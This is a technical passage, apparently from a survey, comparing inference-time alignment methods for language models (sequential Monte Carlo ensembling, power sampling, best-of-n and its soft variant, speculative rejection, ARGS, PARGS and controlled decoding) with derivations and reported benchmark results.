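Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the gap in GPT-2, a model from 2019. They gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions that were likely under both. They generated 200 completions with a search that favoured high token-level products, then scored each in two ways. The token-level score multiplied the two next-token distributions and normalised the result at each step. The whole-string score multiplied the finished completion's probabilities under the two prompts.

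As a check, GPT-2 was prompted for the combination directly, with "My favorite physicist and author is". The probabilities under this joint prompt had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-string scores and 0.090 with the token-level scores, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero. Token-level mixing gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The word "a" is likely to come next after either single prompt, but many continuations that begin with it are unlikely as a whole.

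The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The search selected completions with high token-level scores, which narrows the range of those scores and tends to lower their correlation with anything else. The contrast also comes from a single pair of prompts, chosen because they point to different people, whereas a reference model and its aligned version usually agree on far more tokens.

### Correcting the error with sequential Monte Carlo

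Because the error comes from dividing by the wrong constants, a sampler can correct it by keeping a record of them. Chan and colleagues do this with sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many partial responses, called particles, at the same time. For a product of models, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start M empty responses with equal weights.
2. Extend each response by one token, drawn with the ordinary token-level rule.
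3. Multiply each response's weight by the constant that the rule divided by at that step.
4. Check whether a few responses hold most of the weight. If so, draw M responses from the current set with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and give the new set equal weights. This step drops weak partial responses and copies strong ones.
5. Continue until every response has ended, then return one at random in proportion to its weight.

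Suppose 41 particles run on the four-response example at λ = 2. On average, 25 start with A and 16 with B. The second step multiplies the weight of the A group by 1.36, which raises its total from 25 to 34, and leaves the B group at 16. A's share of the weight is then 34/50, or 0.68, as in the exact mixture.

The result is approximate with finitely many particles, but it converges to the exact mixture as the number of particles, M, grows. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of samples needed for simple reweighting grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that generates the samples. That divergence tends to accumulate over a long response, so the method drops some partial responses and copies others during generation.

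The weights also come late; in the example, they show that A was a better opening only after the second token. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for outputs that must follow a fixed format, such as JSON, a notation for structured data. The usual decoder blocks only tokens that break the format immediately, so it can keep opening brackets until too few tokens remain to close them.

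One form of look-ahead blocks any token from which no valid ending fits in the remaining length. A second also uses a small statistical model to estimate how likely the valid endings are. With either one, sequential Monte Carlo needed significantly fewer particles to approach its target. Learned prefix values serve a similar purpose in reward-guided decoding.

### Models with different tokenisers

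If one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and another splits it into "un" and "happy", the models have no common next token whose probabilities we can multiply.

Chan and colleagues convert each model into a distribution over bytes, the units in which computers store text. The same string of bytes can come from several token sequences, so its probability is the sum of their probabilities. Computing the exact sum would be too slow, so the algorithm tracks up to 20 likely ways of dividing the text into tokens and discards the rest. It then runs the five steps above with bytes in place of tokens. Unlike this algorithm, the byte-level proxy-tuning described in the previous section has no weights to correct the whole-response error.

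The conversion is slow because a token usually contains several bytes, and each byte requires its own step. On a JSON task with ten particles, byte-level sampling took between 76 and 155 seconds per answer, compared with less than five seconds for token-level sampling.

### Does a better approximation give better answers?

The main experiments combined two prompts for the same model, using three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers tested 100 examples with five random seeds. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with ten particles, as percentages of correct answers:

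| Task | Better single prompt | Average of probabilities | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Following a JSON format | 86.1 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| School arithmetic | 73.6 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 58.3 | 49.7 | 54.5 | 57.2 |

The product has the same form as DeRa's geometric mixture at λ = 0.5. The minimum gives each response the lower of its two probabilities before normalising, so it also favours answers that are likely under both prompts. An exact average of probabilities can't be more accurate than the better prompt, because its expected accuracy is the average of the two prompts' accuracies. The small advantages in the third column therefore come from approximation or sampling error.

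Combining prompts did not always help, because a weak prompt can lower the accuracy of a strong one. Qwen2.5 7B solved 84.8% of the arithmetic problems with its better prompt, 66.8% with the other and 77.2% with the product of the two.

These figures compare mixtures with single prompts. Varying the number of particles, M, shows how much correcting the token-level error helps, because using one particle is ordinary token-level mixing. For the product and the minimum, accuracy tended to rise over the first few particles and was stable beyond ten. The estimated closeness to the exact mixture improved little after 10 to 25 particles.

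On word sorting with Phi-4, the better prompt alone and token-level mixing of the two prompts both scored 26.2%, while the corrected product scored 28.5%. The whole gain in this case therefore came from the correction, although the 95% confidence intervals for the two kinds of mixing overlap slightly.

Turning off the dropping and copying changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of nine comparisons, so most of the benefit came from the weights. For short outputs like these, a decoder could generate ten complete responses by ordinary mixing and pick one with probability proportional to its weight, with almost the same result. Longer responses would be a harder test because their weights are likely to become more uneven.

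The correction takes extra time. On the JSON task, Llama took 0.33 seconds per answer on its own, 1.93 seconds with token-level mixing, 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 seconds with 75. Ten particles provide most of the improvement and take a little over twice as long as token-level mixing.

### Low temperature and power sampling

The same error occurs with a single model. Temperature is a common setting that makes a model's choices more or less predictable. Sampling at temperature 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α and normalises, so a temperature below 1 favours likely tokens. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each complete response to the power α:

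p_α(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^α

The power distribution is a tilted distribution in which the reward is the model's own log-probability and 1/β is α − 1. In the four-response example, the reference model is uniform, so the exact mixture at λ = 2 is also the power distribution of the aligned model for α = 2, and the token-level mixture is the aligned model at temperature 1/2.

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that low-temperature sampling generally differs from power sampling. Power sampling favours a token that leads to a few very likely continuations, while low-temperature sampling can favour one that leads to many mediocre continuations.

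Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate this with a model that answers "2 + 2" either by planning, with probability 0.4, or by guessing, with probability 0.6. Planning gives the correct answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%. At α = 4, low temperature reduces the probability of planning to about 0.17, because guessing is the more likely first step. Power sampling raises it to about 0.55, because the plan followed by the correct answer is the most likely response. It follows that the model is correct 71% of the time at its normal setting, 74% at low temperature and 86% with power sampling.

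Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that repeatedly revises a draft. Their sampler writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It accepts or rejects the rewrite by comparing the probabilities of the old and new versions, each raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the sampler was to propose each one. After ten attempts, it moves to the next block. On 500 mathematics problems, this required about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

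The table shows accuracy on those problems, with α = 4 and the matching temperature of 0.25. The last column shows the accuracy of models trained on mathematics with a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Model | Normal sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
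| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Low temperature alone provided 63% to 77% of the gain from power sampling. Working with whole responses added 3 to 8 percentage points but required much more computation. On a test of general helpfulness, Phi-3.5-mini scored slightly higher at low temperature than with power sampling.

Later work has reduced the computing time. Ji and colleagues prove that the exact token rule is the low-temperature rule multiplied by a factor for each token's likely future, which is the look-ahead that token-level mixing lacks. The factor doesn't matter at the last token, as with the second token in the four-response example, which was already correct. Their sampler estimates the factor by generating eight trial continuations for each of the eight most likely candidate tokens. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this cut the average time per mathematics problem from 2.5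 minutes to 0.22 minutes, with a similar accuracy of 75.8%.

*Power-SMC* (2026) weights and resamples partial responses, as in the algorithm above, so it doesn't need trial continuations. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) revises responses as Karan and Du do, but mostly at positions where the model is uncertain.

Higher accuracy does not prove that a sampler is closer to its target. Ji and colleagues' method and Karan and Du's aim at the same distribution, but on a set of programming problems with Qwen2.5-7B, the first scored 75.6% and the second 62.2%. A gap this large suggests that at least one of them is not close to that distribution.

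The target itself can also be poor. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on harder competition problems. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling solved 10.0%, the same as standard sampling, while always choosing the most likely token solved 11.1%. On 30 problems from 2025, power sampling solved 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for always choosing the most likely token. Across the competition problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text can be very probable under a language model, so a sampler that favors probable responses may produce more of it.

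### When the error matters

Despite this error, DeRa's win rates stayed close to those of retrained models even for λ above 1. Win rates are not very sensitive to the error. In the four-response example at λ = 2, the exact mixture wins 72.5% of the time against the reference model, and the token-level mixture wins 70.2%. With 1,000 prompts, as in DeRa's summarisation experiment, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of this size could easily go unnoticed. It would also rarely change which regularisation strength a developer chose.

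The error should matter more when λ is well above 1, when the two models disagree strongly, or when an early choice leads to continuations that vary widely in quality. A polite opening to a chat response probably leaves most good answers available, but the choice of method for a mathematics problem can decide whether the answer is right, which is consistent with the extra points from power sampling. There is less direct evidence for logit mixing. Chan and colleagues combined different prompts and different models using positive weights that sum to one, so they did not test extrapolation, where the theory predicts the largest errors.

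Correcting the error might not fix the incoherent text that DeRa produces at high λ. In the earlier three-token example, alignment training had accidentally made a stray number more likely. At λ = 2, the normalising constant at that step is about 2.33, and the stray number contributes 0.84 of it. Sequential Monte Carlo would multiply the weight of every partial response that reached this step by 2.33, partly because of that accident. More accurate sampling helps only to the extent that the difference between the two models reflects what people prefer.

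## How close does best-of-n come to the same target, and at what price?

Best-of-n ranks complete responses, so it avoids the token-by-token error of logit mixing. It needs only a reference model to generate the responses and a reward model to rank them, with no aligned model or access to logits. It still departs from the tilted distribution because it uses only the order of the rewards, while the tilted distribution depends on how far apart they are.

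### The distribution of the winner

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution that best-of-n samples from. Arrange all possible responses along a line from 0 to 1, from the lowest reward to the highest, and give each one a stretch as long as its reference probability. Sampling from the reference model is then the same as picking a random point on the line and returning the response whose stretch contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. The chance that all n points fall to the left of a position τ is τⁿ, so the probability that best-of-n returns y is

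π_n(y|x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Here F(y) is the probability that a reference response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. The formula assumes every response has a different reward. Responses with equal rewards split their combined probability in proportion to their reference probabilities.

In the four-response example with n = 2, best-of-2 returns AB only if both draws are AB, which has probability 1/16. It returns AA if at least one draw is AA, which has probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. BA and BB each have probability 1/4. The table compares these probabilities with those of the tilted distribution at λ = 1.2 (β = 1/1.2), which has almost the same KL divergence.

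| | Reference | Best-of-2 | Tilted, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.485 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.092 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.211 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.211 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| Mean reward | 0.693 | 0.953 | 0.966 |
| Win rate over the reference | 50% | 64.1% | 64.8% |

Best-of-2 achieves about 95% of the tilted distribution's gain in reward. It is better at avoiding the worst response, AB, but returns the best one less often.

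### Formulas for win rate and KL divergence

Two short formulas describe best-of-n when rewards are continuous, so that ties never occur. For the win rate, Beirami and colleagues suggest imagining n + 1 draws from the reference model, of which n go to best-of-n and one serves as the opponent. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the opponent wins one time in n + 1:

win rate = n/(n + 1)

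The same reward model both selects the response and scores it here, so a better measure of quality may give a different result. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* that, on school arithmetic problems, the selected response's score kept rising with n while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

The KL divergence also follows from the line. A single random point has density 1 everywhere, and the rightmost of n points has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at position u. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of their ratio, log n + (n − 1) log u, over positions of the rightmost point. The average of log u for that point is −1/n, which gives

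KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Several earlier papers treat this formula as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound when the possible responses are discrete, as they are for text. Each response covers a stretch of the line, so taking the maximum of more points often moves the selected point further right within the same stretch. The formula counts that movement even though the response doesn't change.

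They illustrate this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the distribution approaches one that always returns the better output, whose KL divergence from the reference is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula exceeds this limit at n = 5 and keeps growing. In the four-response example, it gives 0.193 nats for best-of-2, where the true value is 0.158. At n = 10 it gives 1.40, where the true value is 1.13. The formula's value is then higher than the 1.386 nats of a system that always answers AA.

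The win-rate formula is an upper bound for the same reason. If the reference model has only two possible outputs, each equally likely, the win rate approaches 75% as n grows, instead of 100%, because the reference model gives the better answer half the time and each of those ties counts as half a win.

The size of the error depends on how likely the most probable response is. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a reference probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million and n = 100, this bound is about 0.02 nats, so the formula is reliable for long, varied answers. It is much less accurate for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model produces the same few sentences. In a test of Google's Gemma 9B on this kind of prompt, the formula was noticeably too high even at n of about 20.

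This correction favours best-of-n. Papers that plotted its reward or win rate against the formula's KL divergence overstated how far best-of-n moves from the reference model.

### How close best-of-n is to the best possible trade-off

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compare best-of-n with the tilted distribution by writing both as the reference distribution multiplied by a weight. Let Q(y) be the share of reference responses that score no higher than y. For continuous rewards, the weights are as follows, up to a constant:

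| Distribution | Weight on the reference probability |
|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | exp(r/β) |
| Best-of-n | Qⁿ⁻¹, which equals exp((n − 1) log Q) |
| Highest win rate for a given KL divergence | exp(cQ), where c sets the KL divergence |

Best-of-n is therefore also a tilted distribution, but its reward is log Q and its regularisation strength is 1/(n − 1). The last row follows because a method's win rate over the reference model is the average of Q over its responses. Maximising the win rate with a KL penalty is then the usual RLHF objective with Q as the reward, and it has the usual solution.

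Gui and colleagues compare the second and third distributions at equal KL divergence. The two win rates always differ by less than one percentage point. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum about 67.6%, and it shrinks as n grows. So no other method, trained or untrained, can achieve a much higher win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence.

The result is about win rate and does not carry over to mean reward. Raising the reward of AA to 10, as in the first section, greatly changes the tilted distribution but has no effect on best-of-2. The tilted distribution and best-of-2 agree closely in the four-response example because its rewards happen to rise in equal steps with the responses' scores against the reference model. Best-of-n ignores the spacing between rewards, which is a fault only if that spacing is meaningful, and Sriraman and Block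 doubt that it is.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for continuous rewards, best-of-n and the tilted distribution coincide exactly when rewards have a maximum and each response's shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution with mean (n − 1)β. In that case, r/β equals (n − 1) log Q plus a constant, so the first two weights in the table are the same. There is no general reason for a reward model's scores to follow this pattern, and even if they did, changing n would require changing β.

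### What happens for very long responses

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) study whether the two distributions converge as responses get longer. They first show that closeness in reward implies closeness in distribution. If a method has no more KL divergence from the base model than a tilted distribution does, and its mean reward is within ε of the tilted distribution's, then its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β. In the four-response example, the mean reward of best-of-2 is 0.0128 too low at β = 1/1.2, so the bound is 0.0154 nats, and the true value is 0.0145.

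They then prove that best-of-n does come this close in a simplified setting, where the model draws each token independently and the reward is the sum of individual token scores. As responses get longer, the mean reward of best-of-n with n = exp(Δ) approaches that of the tilted distribution with KL divergence Δ. Intuitively, the most likely way for many small scores to add up to an unusually high reward is for every token to come from a slightly tilted distribution, so the best of many samples looks much like a typical sample from that distribution. In one example with a three-token vocabulary and ten-token responses, about three candidates were enough to match the average token frequencies closely.

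Real language models do not draw tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and to rewards that sum scores for neighbouring pieces of text. For responses of length m and n = exp(mδ) samples, they prove that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

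This result has three limits. The divergence per token vanishes, but the total over the response could still grow, though more slowly than the response's length. The assumption about rewards excludes many practical cases, such as judging whether a proof is correct, which is not a sum of local scores. And n has to grow exponentially with length: a shift of 0.02 nats per token needs about 22,000 candidates for a 500-token answer and 485 million for a 1,000-token one. The theorems help explain why best-of-n performs well for its KL divergence, but nobody could run the setting they describe at scale.

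### How many samples a given distance needs

For all but the smallest n, the KL formula is close to log n − 1, so reaching a given divergence takes about exp(KL + 1) samples. Each additional nat of divergence multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7.

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate over the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
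| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 400 | 4.99 | 99.8% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

A better rule for choosing among the candidates would make little difference. Any rule can only return one of the n draws, so it can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model. The KL divergence from the reference model is therefore at most log n, and reaching 10 nats would take at least 22,000 samples.

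Logit mixing has no such limit. It runs two models for every token whether λ is 0.5 or 5, so a larger shift takes no extra compute. However, it requires a model that has already been aligned, and DeRa's output became incoherent at high λ. Best-of-n is less prone to incoherence because it returns only text that the reference model generated. If the reference model produces a garbled answer once in a million samples, best-of-n with n = 100 returns that answer at most once in 10,000 responses, even if the reward model gives it the highest score.

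The table also shows that a high win rate takes few samples. Nine are enough to win 90% of the time, at a KL divergence of only 1.3 nats, because the winner only has to rank above most reference responses. Going from 400 samples to 60,000 doubles the KL divergence but adds less than a quarter of a percentage point to the win rate, which was already close to 100%. This fits an early practical finding in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost in human preference.

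A trained model's KL divergence is therefore a poor predictor of how many samples best-of-n needs to match the model's quality. Training can also change features that the reward does not measure, and these changes add to the KL divergence without improving the win rate.

However, the win rates in the table are against the reference model, and best-of-n needs more samples to match a stronger model. If an aligned model's typical answer is better than 99.9% of the reference model's answers, best-of-n needs about 700 samples to match it half the time. The number is far higher if the reference model almost never produces an answer that good. This may be why Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) say in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that best-of-n may need between 1,000 and 60,000 samples to rival the best training methods, while practical systems use 4 to 128.

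A system can save some of this work by drawing responses until one exceeds a fixed reward threshold, instead of always drawing n. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If one in five reference responses passes the threshold, the method wins 90% of the time after an average of five draws, while best-of-n needs nine. Its KL divergence is higher, at 1.6 nats instead of 1.3. For a given win rate, rewind-and-repeat therefore needs less computation but moves further from the reference model. An operator would also have to find a suitable threshold for each prompt.

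Developers can also draw the multiple samples during training instead of at inference. Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to imitate its own best-of-8 distribution, using the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. Training on the best responses alone helped only marginally. Adding an objective that sets how much more likely the best response should be than the worst worked far better, and the resulting model had a higher win rate at a given KL divergence than models trained with DPO and a related method. Those models reached comparable win rates only when their responses were nearly twice as long as the reference model's. This approach removes the extra sampling at inference, but it requires access to the weights, and n must be chosen before training.

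### Soft best-of-n

Plain best-of-n has only one setting, n, which controls both the computing cost and the strength of selection. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) separates the two. The method draws n responses as before, but then selects one at random, giving candidate i the probability

exp(r_i/β) / (exp(r_1/β) + … + exp(r_n/β))

As β approaches zero, this method becomes plain best-of-n. For very large β, every candidate is about equally likely to be chosen, so the output approximately follows the reference model. For any fixed β, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, because the average of exp(r/β) over the candidates becomes an accurate estimate of the partition function Z.

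In the four-response example with β = 1, if the two candidates are AA and AB, soft best-of-2 picks AA with probability 4/5, which is also the probability that a labeller prefers AA under the Bradley–Terry model. Averaging over all possible pairs gives 32.9% for AA, 17.1% for AB and 25% each for BA and BB. The target is 44.4% for AA, 11.1% for AB and 22.2% each for BA and BB. Two candidates are too few to match the target because AA is often not among them, but the KL divergence of the target from this distribution is only 0.033 nats.

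The paper proves that this divergence is at most log(1 + C²/n), where C is the ratio of the standard deviation of exp(r/β) to its mean under the reference model. The error thus shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the paper shows that no faster rate is possible in general. In the example, C² is 0.23, so the bound is 0.111 nats at n = 2 and 0.023 at n = 10.

C grows quickly as β falls. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's worst-case bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats with 14 candidates at β = 0.5, but only with about 55,000 at β = 0.1. This is the rare-response problem described in the first section.

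Plain best-of-n can fall much further short of the best reward possible at its KL divergence than it did in the four-response example. The paper illustrates this with three responses that have reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-2 raises the mean reward from 0.086 to 0.145, while the tilted distribution with the same KL divergence reaches 0.174. Much of best-of-2's KL divergence comes from making the middle response more likely, though its reward is only a little higher than the lowest. In this example, plain best-of-n comes close to the best trade-off only when n is about 50. Soft best-of-n can stay close to it throughout if n and β are chosen well.

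Soft best-of-n is the better choice for sampling from the tilted distribution. If an operator only wants the highest-scoring answer from candidates already generated, its random selection just lowers the reward. Guided speculative inference (Geuter and colleagues) builds on the same rule but uses a smaller model to propose the candidates.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Best-of-n finishes every candidate, including those that look poor after a few sentences. Sun and colleagues' method, speculative rejection, uses partial scores to stop weak candidates early. In one of their examples, a user asks for help breaking into a bank account. A refusal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 when complete, while an answer that started to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50.

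To estimate the possible saving, they generated 1,000 responses to one prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were substantially correlated. Stopping every response whose partial score was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. A real system cannot do this because it does not know the winner's partial score in advance.

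Speculative rejection instead lets the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) decide when to drop candidates. Each response takes up more memory as it gets longer, so a GPU that can finish only 120 responses at once can start thousands. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start as many responses as the GPU can hold while they are short, for example 5,000.
2. When memory is almost full, score all the unfinished responses with the reward model.
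3. Drop a fixed share of the lowest-scoring ones, such as half, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat until every remaining response is complete, then return the one with the highest score.

Sun and colleagues tested speculative rejection on prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions. With Llama-3-8B and a 7B reward model, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match in a similar time. The reduction in GPUs was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter answers leave fewer opportunities to drop candidates.

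They also asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the answers with those of best-of-120, the largest version that fits on one GPU. These are the win rates with a second reward model:

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-960 (8 GPUs) | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-3840 (32 GPUs) | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection (1 GPU) | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

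For Mistral-7B, the result is only slightly better than best-of-960, so the saving is closer to a factor of 8 than 32. For Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection did much better than best-of-3840, even though best-of-n hardly improved beyond 480 samples, so a larger effective n is unlikely to explain the result. Early rejection may instead favour a different kind of answer that GPT-4-Turbo preferred, such as one that makes its main point in the first few sentences.

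The method relies on partial scores from reward models trained on complete responses, and Sun and colleagues expect the correlation between partial and final scores to vary by prompt. They suggest training reward models to predict the final score from an unfinished response. Even an accurate prediction of the average final score would not always be enough. In the four-response example, responses that start with A and those that start with B both have an average reward of 0.693, but only those that start with A can become AA.

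## How does reward-guided decoding judge an unfinished response?

Speculative rejection scores unfinished responses only to decide which candidates to drop. Reward-guided decoding uses such scores to choose the text itself, one token or one short block at a time. For a candidate token v that would follow the text so far, the general rule is

score(v) = log π_ref(v | text so far) + w · (estimate for the text so far plus v)

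A decoder can pick the token with the highest score, or apply softmax to the scores and sample a token, in which case w corresponds to 1/β.

The exact token rule for the tilted distribution has this form, with β log E_β as the estimate, where E_β is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible endings. In the four-response example at β = 1, the estimate is ln 2.5 ≈ 0.916 after A and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 after B, so A gets the correct first-token probability of 5/9.

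Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out that computing this value is usually intractable. Four kinds of method replace it with something cheaper:

- ARGS gives the unfinished text to a reward model trained on complete responses.
- Controlled decoding trains a separate model to predict the reward of the finished response.
- Transfer-Q finishes the response from each candidate token and scores the result.
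- Block-wise search compares short segments of text instead of single tokens, using either a reward model or a learned prefix value.

### Scoring a prefix as if it were complete

ARGS, short for "alignment as reward-guided search", is the simplest of these methods because it works with an ordinary reward model. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, describe the following steps:

1. Take the k tokens that the language model considers most likely.
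2. Append each one to the text so far and run the reward model on the result.
3. Multiply each reward by w and add it to the language model's score for that token.
4. Keep the token with the highest total, or sample one by softmax, and repeat.

ARGS was tested with a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. The same reward model both guided the decoding and scored the responses, so a comparison by GPT-4 on 300 prompts is better evidence. GPT-4 rated the ARGS response as better than or equal to the greedy one in 64.33% of cases.

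Raising w increased the average reward only up to a point, after which it fell. The same reward model guided ARGS and scored the complete responses, so over-optimisation can't explain the fall. Evidently, high-scoring prefixes were not leading to high-scoring complete responses. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term reward over the whole answer. ARGS is still used as a baseline, for example in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

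Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, trace the problem to the reward model's training. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only complete responses, and they prove that a reward model can therefore minimise it while giving prefixes any scores. It could give every prefix a score of zero, in which case ARGS would follow the reference model until the last token. In the four-response example, a reward model that scores all four responses correctly could still give A a score of 5 and B a score of 0, or the reverse.

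The theorem establishes what the loss allows, but reward models may do better in practice. A neural network trained on complete responses will often give sensible scores to text that resembles them, and Sun and colleagues found a substantial correlation between scores after 256 tokens and final scores. Rashid and colleagues ran a small test to see how well a reward model judges partial text in practice. Two people saw pairs of summaries, some of them cut short, and picked the more promising one in each pair. A reward model trained on complete summaries agreed with them 80% of the time when the summaries were complete. When only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the text was shown, agreement was 50%, 43% and 50%, about what chance would produce. The test used only ten pairs at each length, and some of the disagreement may arise because people also find it hard to predict how a summary will turn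 out.

### Training the reward model on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues propose a remedy, PARGS, that keeps the decoding rule and changes the training data. They cut both responses in a preference pair at the same length, label the prefix of the preferred response as the winner, and train the reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores determines the probability that a response starting with the first prefix is preferred to one starting with the second.

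This makes the scores meaningful, but they are still not the values that the tilted distribution requires. In the four-response example, a response that starts with A beats one that starts with B two-thirds of the time if it is AA and one-third of the time if it is AB, which is half the time overall. PARGS would therefore give A and B equal scores. Rashid and colleagues prove more generally that their decoder is a ratio of two RLHF policies for different prefix lengths and does not match any single RLHF policy.

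They compared the methods on 100 prompts per task and measured average reward with a separate reward model trained on complete responses:

| Method | Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | General instructions, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (top-k sampling) | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
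| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |

ARGS is greedy, so greedy PARGS is the fairest comparison. Training on prefixes improved the summaries and the answers to general instructions but made no difference in dialogue. Even with sampling, PARGS's advantage over ARGS in dialogue was not statistically significant. On English-to-German translation, ARGS scored lower than unguided decoding (29.4 against 31.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations), while greedy PARGS scored 33.2. These BLEU differences are smaller than the reported margins of error.

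Best-of-10 far outperformed every guided method on the two 7B models. The table's comparison with training is less informative, because the DPO model scored below the reference model on general instructions and was probably a weak baseline. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a University of Waterloo thesis that includes PARGS, concludes that stable guidance needs carefully designed token-level reward models.

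### Predicting the reward of the finished response

Controlled decoding uses a second network, the prefix scorer, to evaluate unfinished text. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value of a prefix as the mean reward of the full responses the reference model generates from it. They train the scorer in one of two ways.

The first, CD-FUDGE, samples complete responses from the reference model, scores them and trains the network to predict the final reward from every prefix. In the four-response example, responses starting with A would earn a reward of 1.386 about half the time and 0 otherwise, so the prediction for A would settle at the mean, 0.693. The second, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's value equals the average value after one more token, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. It trains the network to match its own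 predictions one token later, or the true reward once the response is complete. CD-Q can learn from responses that another model wrote, while CD-FUDGE works best with responses from the reference model.

The mean is 0.693 after B as well, so controlled decoding has no preference between A and B as a first token. This looks like an error, but it is the correct answer to a different optimisation problem. At every step, Mudgal and colleagues choose the next-token distribution π that maximises

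w · (mean gain in value from the next token) − KL(π ‖ π_ref), for the next token only

This objective has the same form as the RLHF objective, so it has the same kind of solution, with each reference probability multiplied by exp(w · value). The value is calculated as if the reference model will write everything after the current token, so the objective does not account for the decoder's influence on later tokens.

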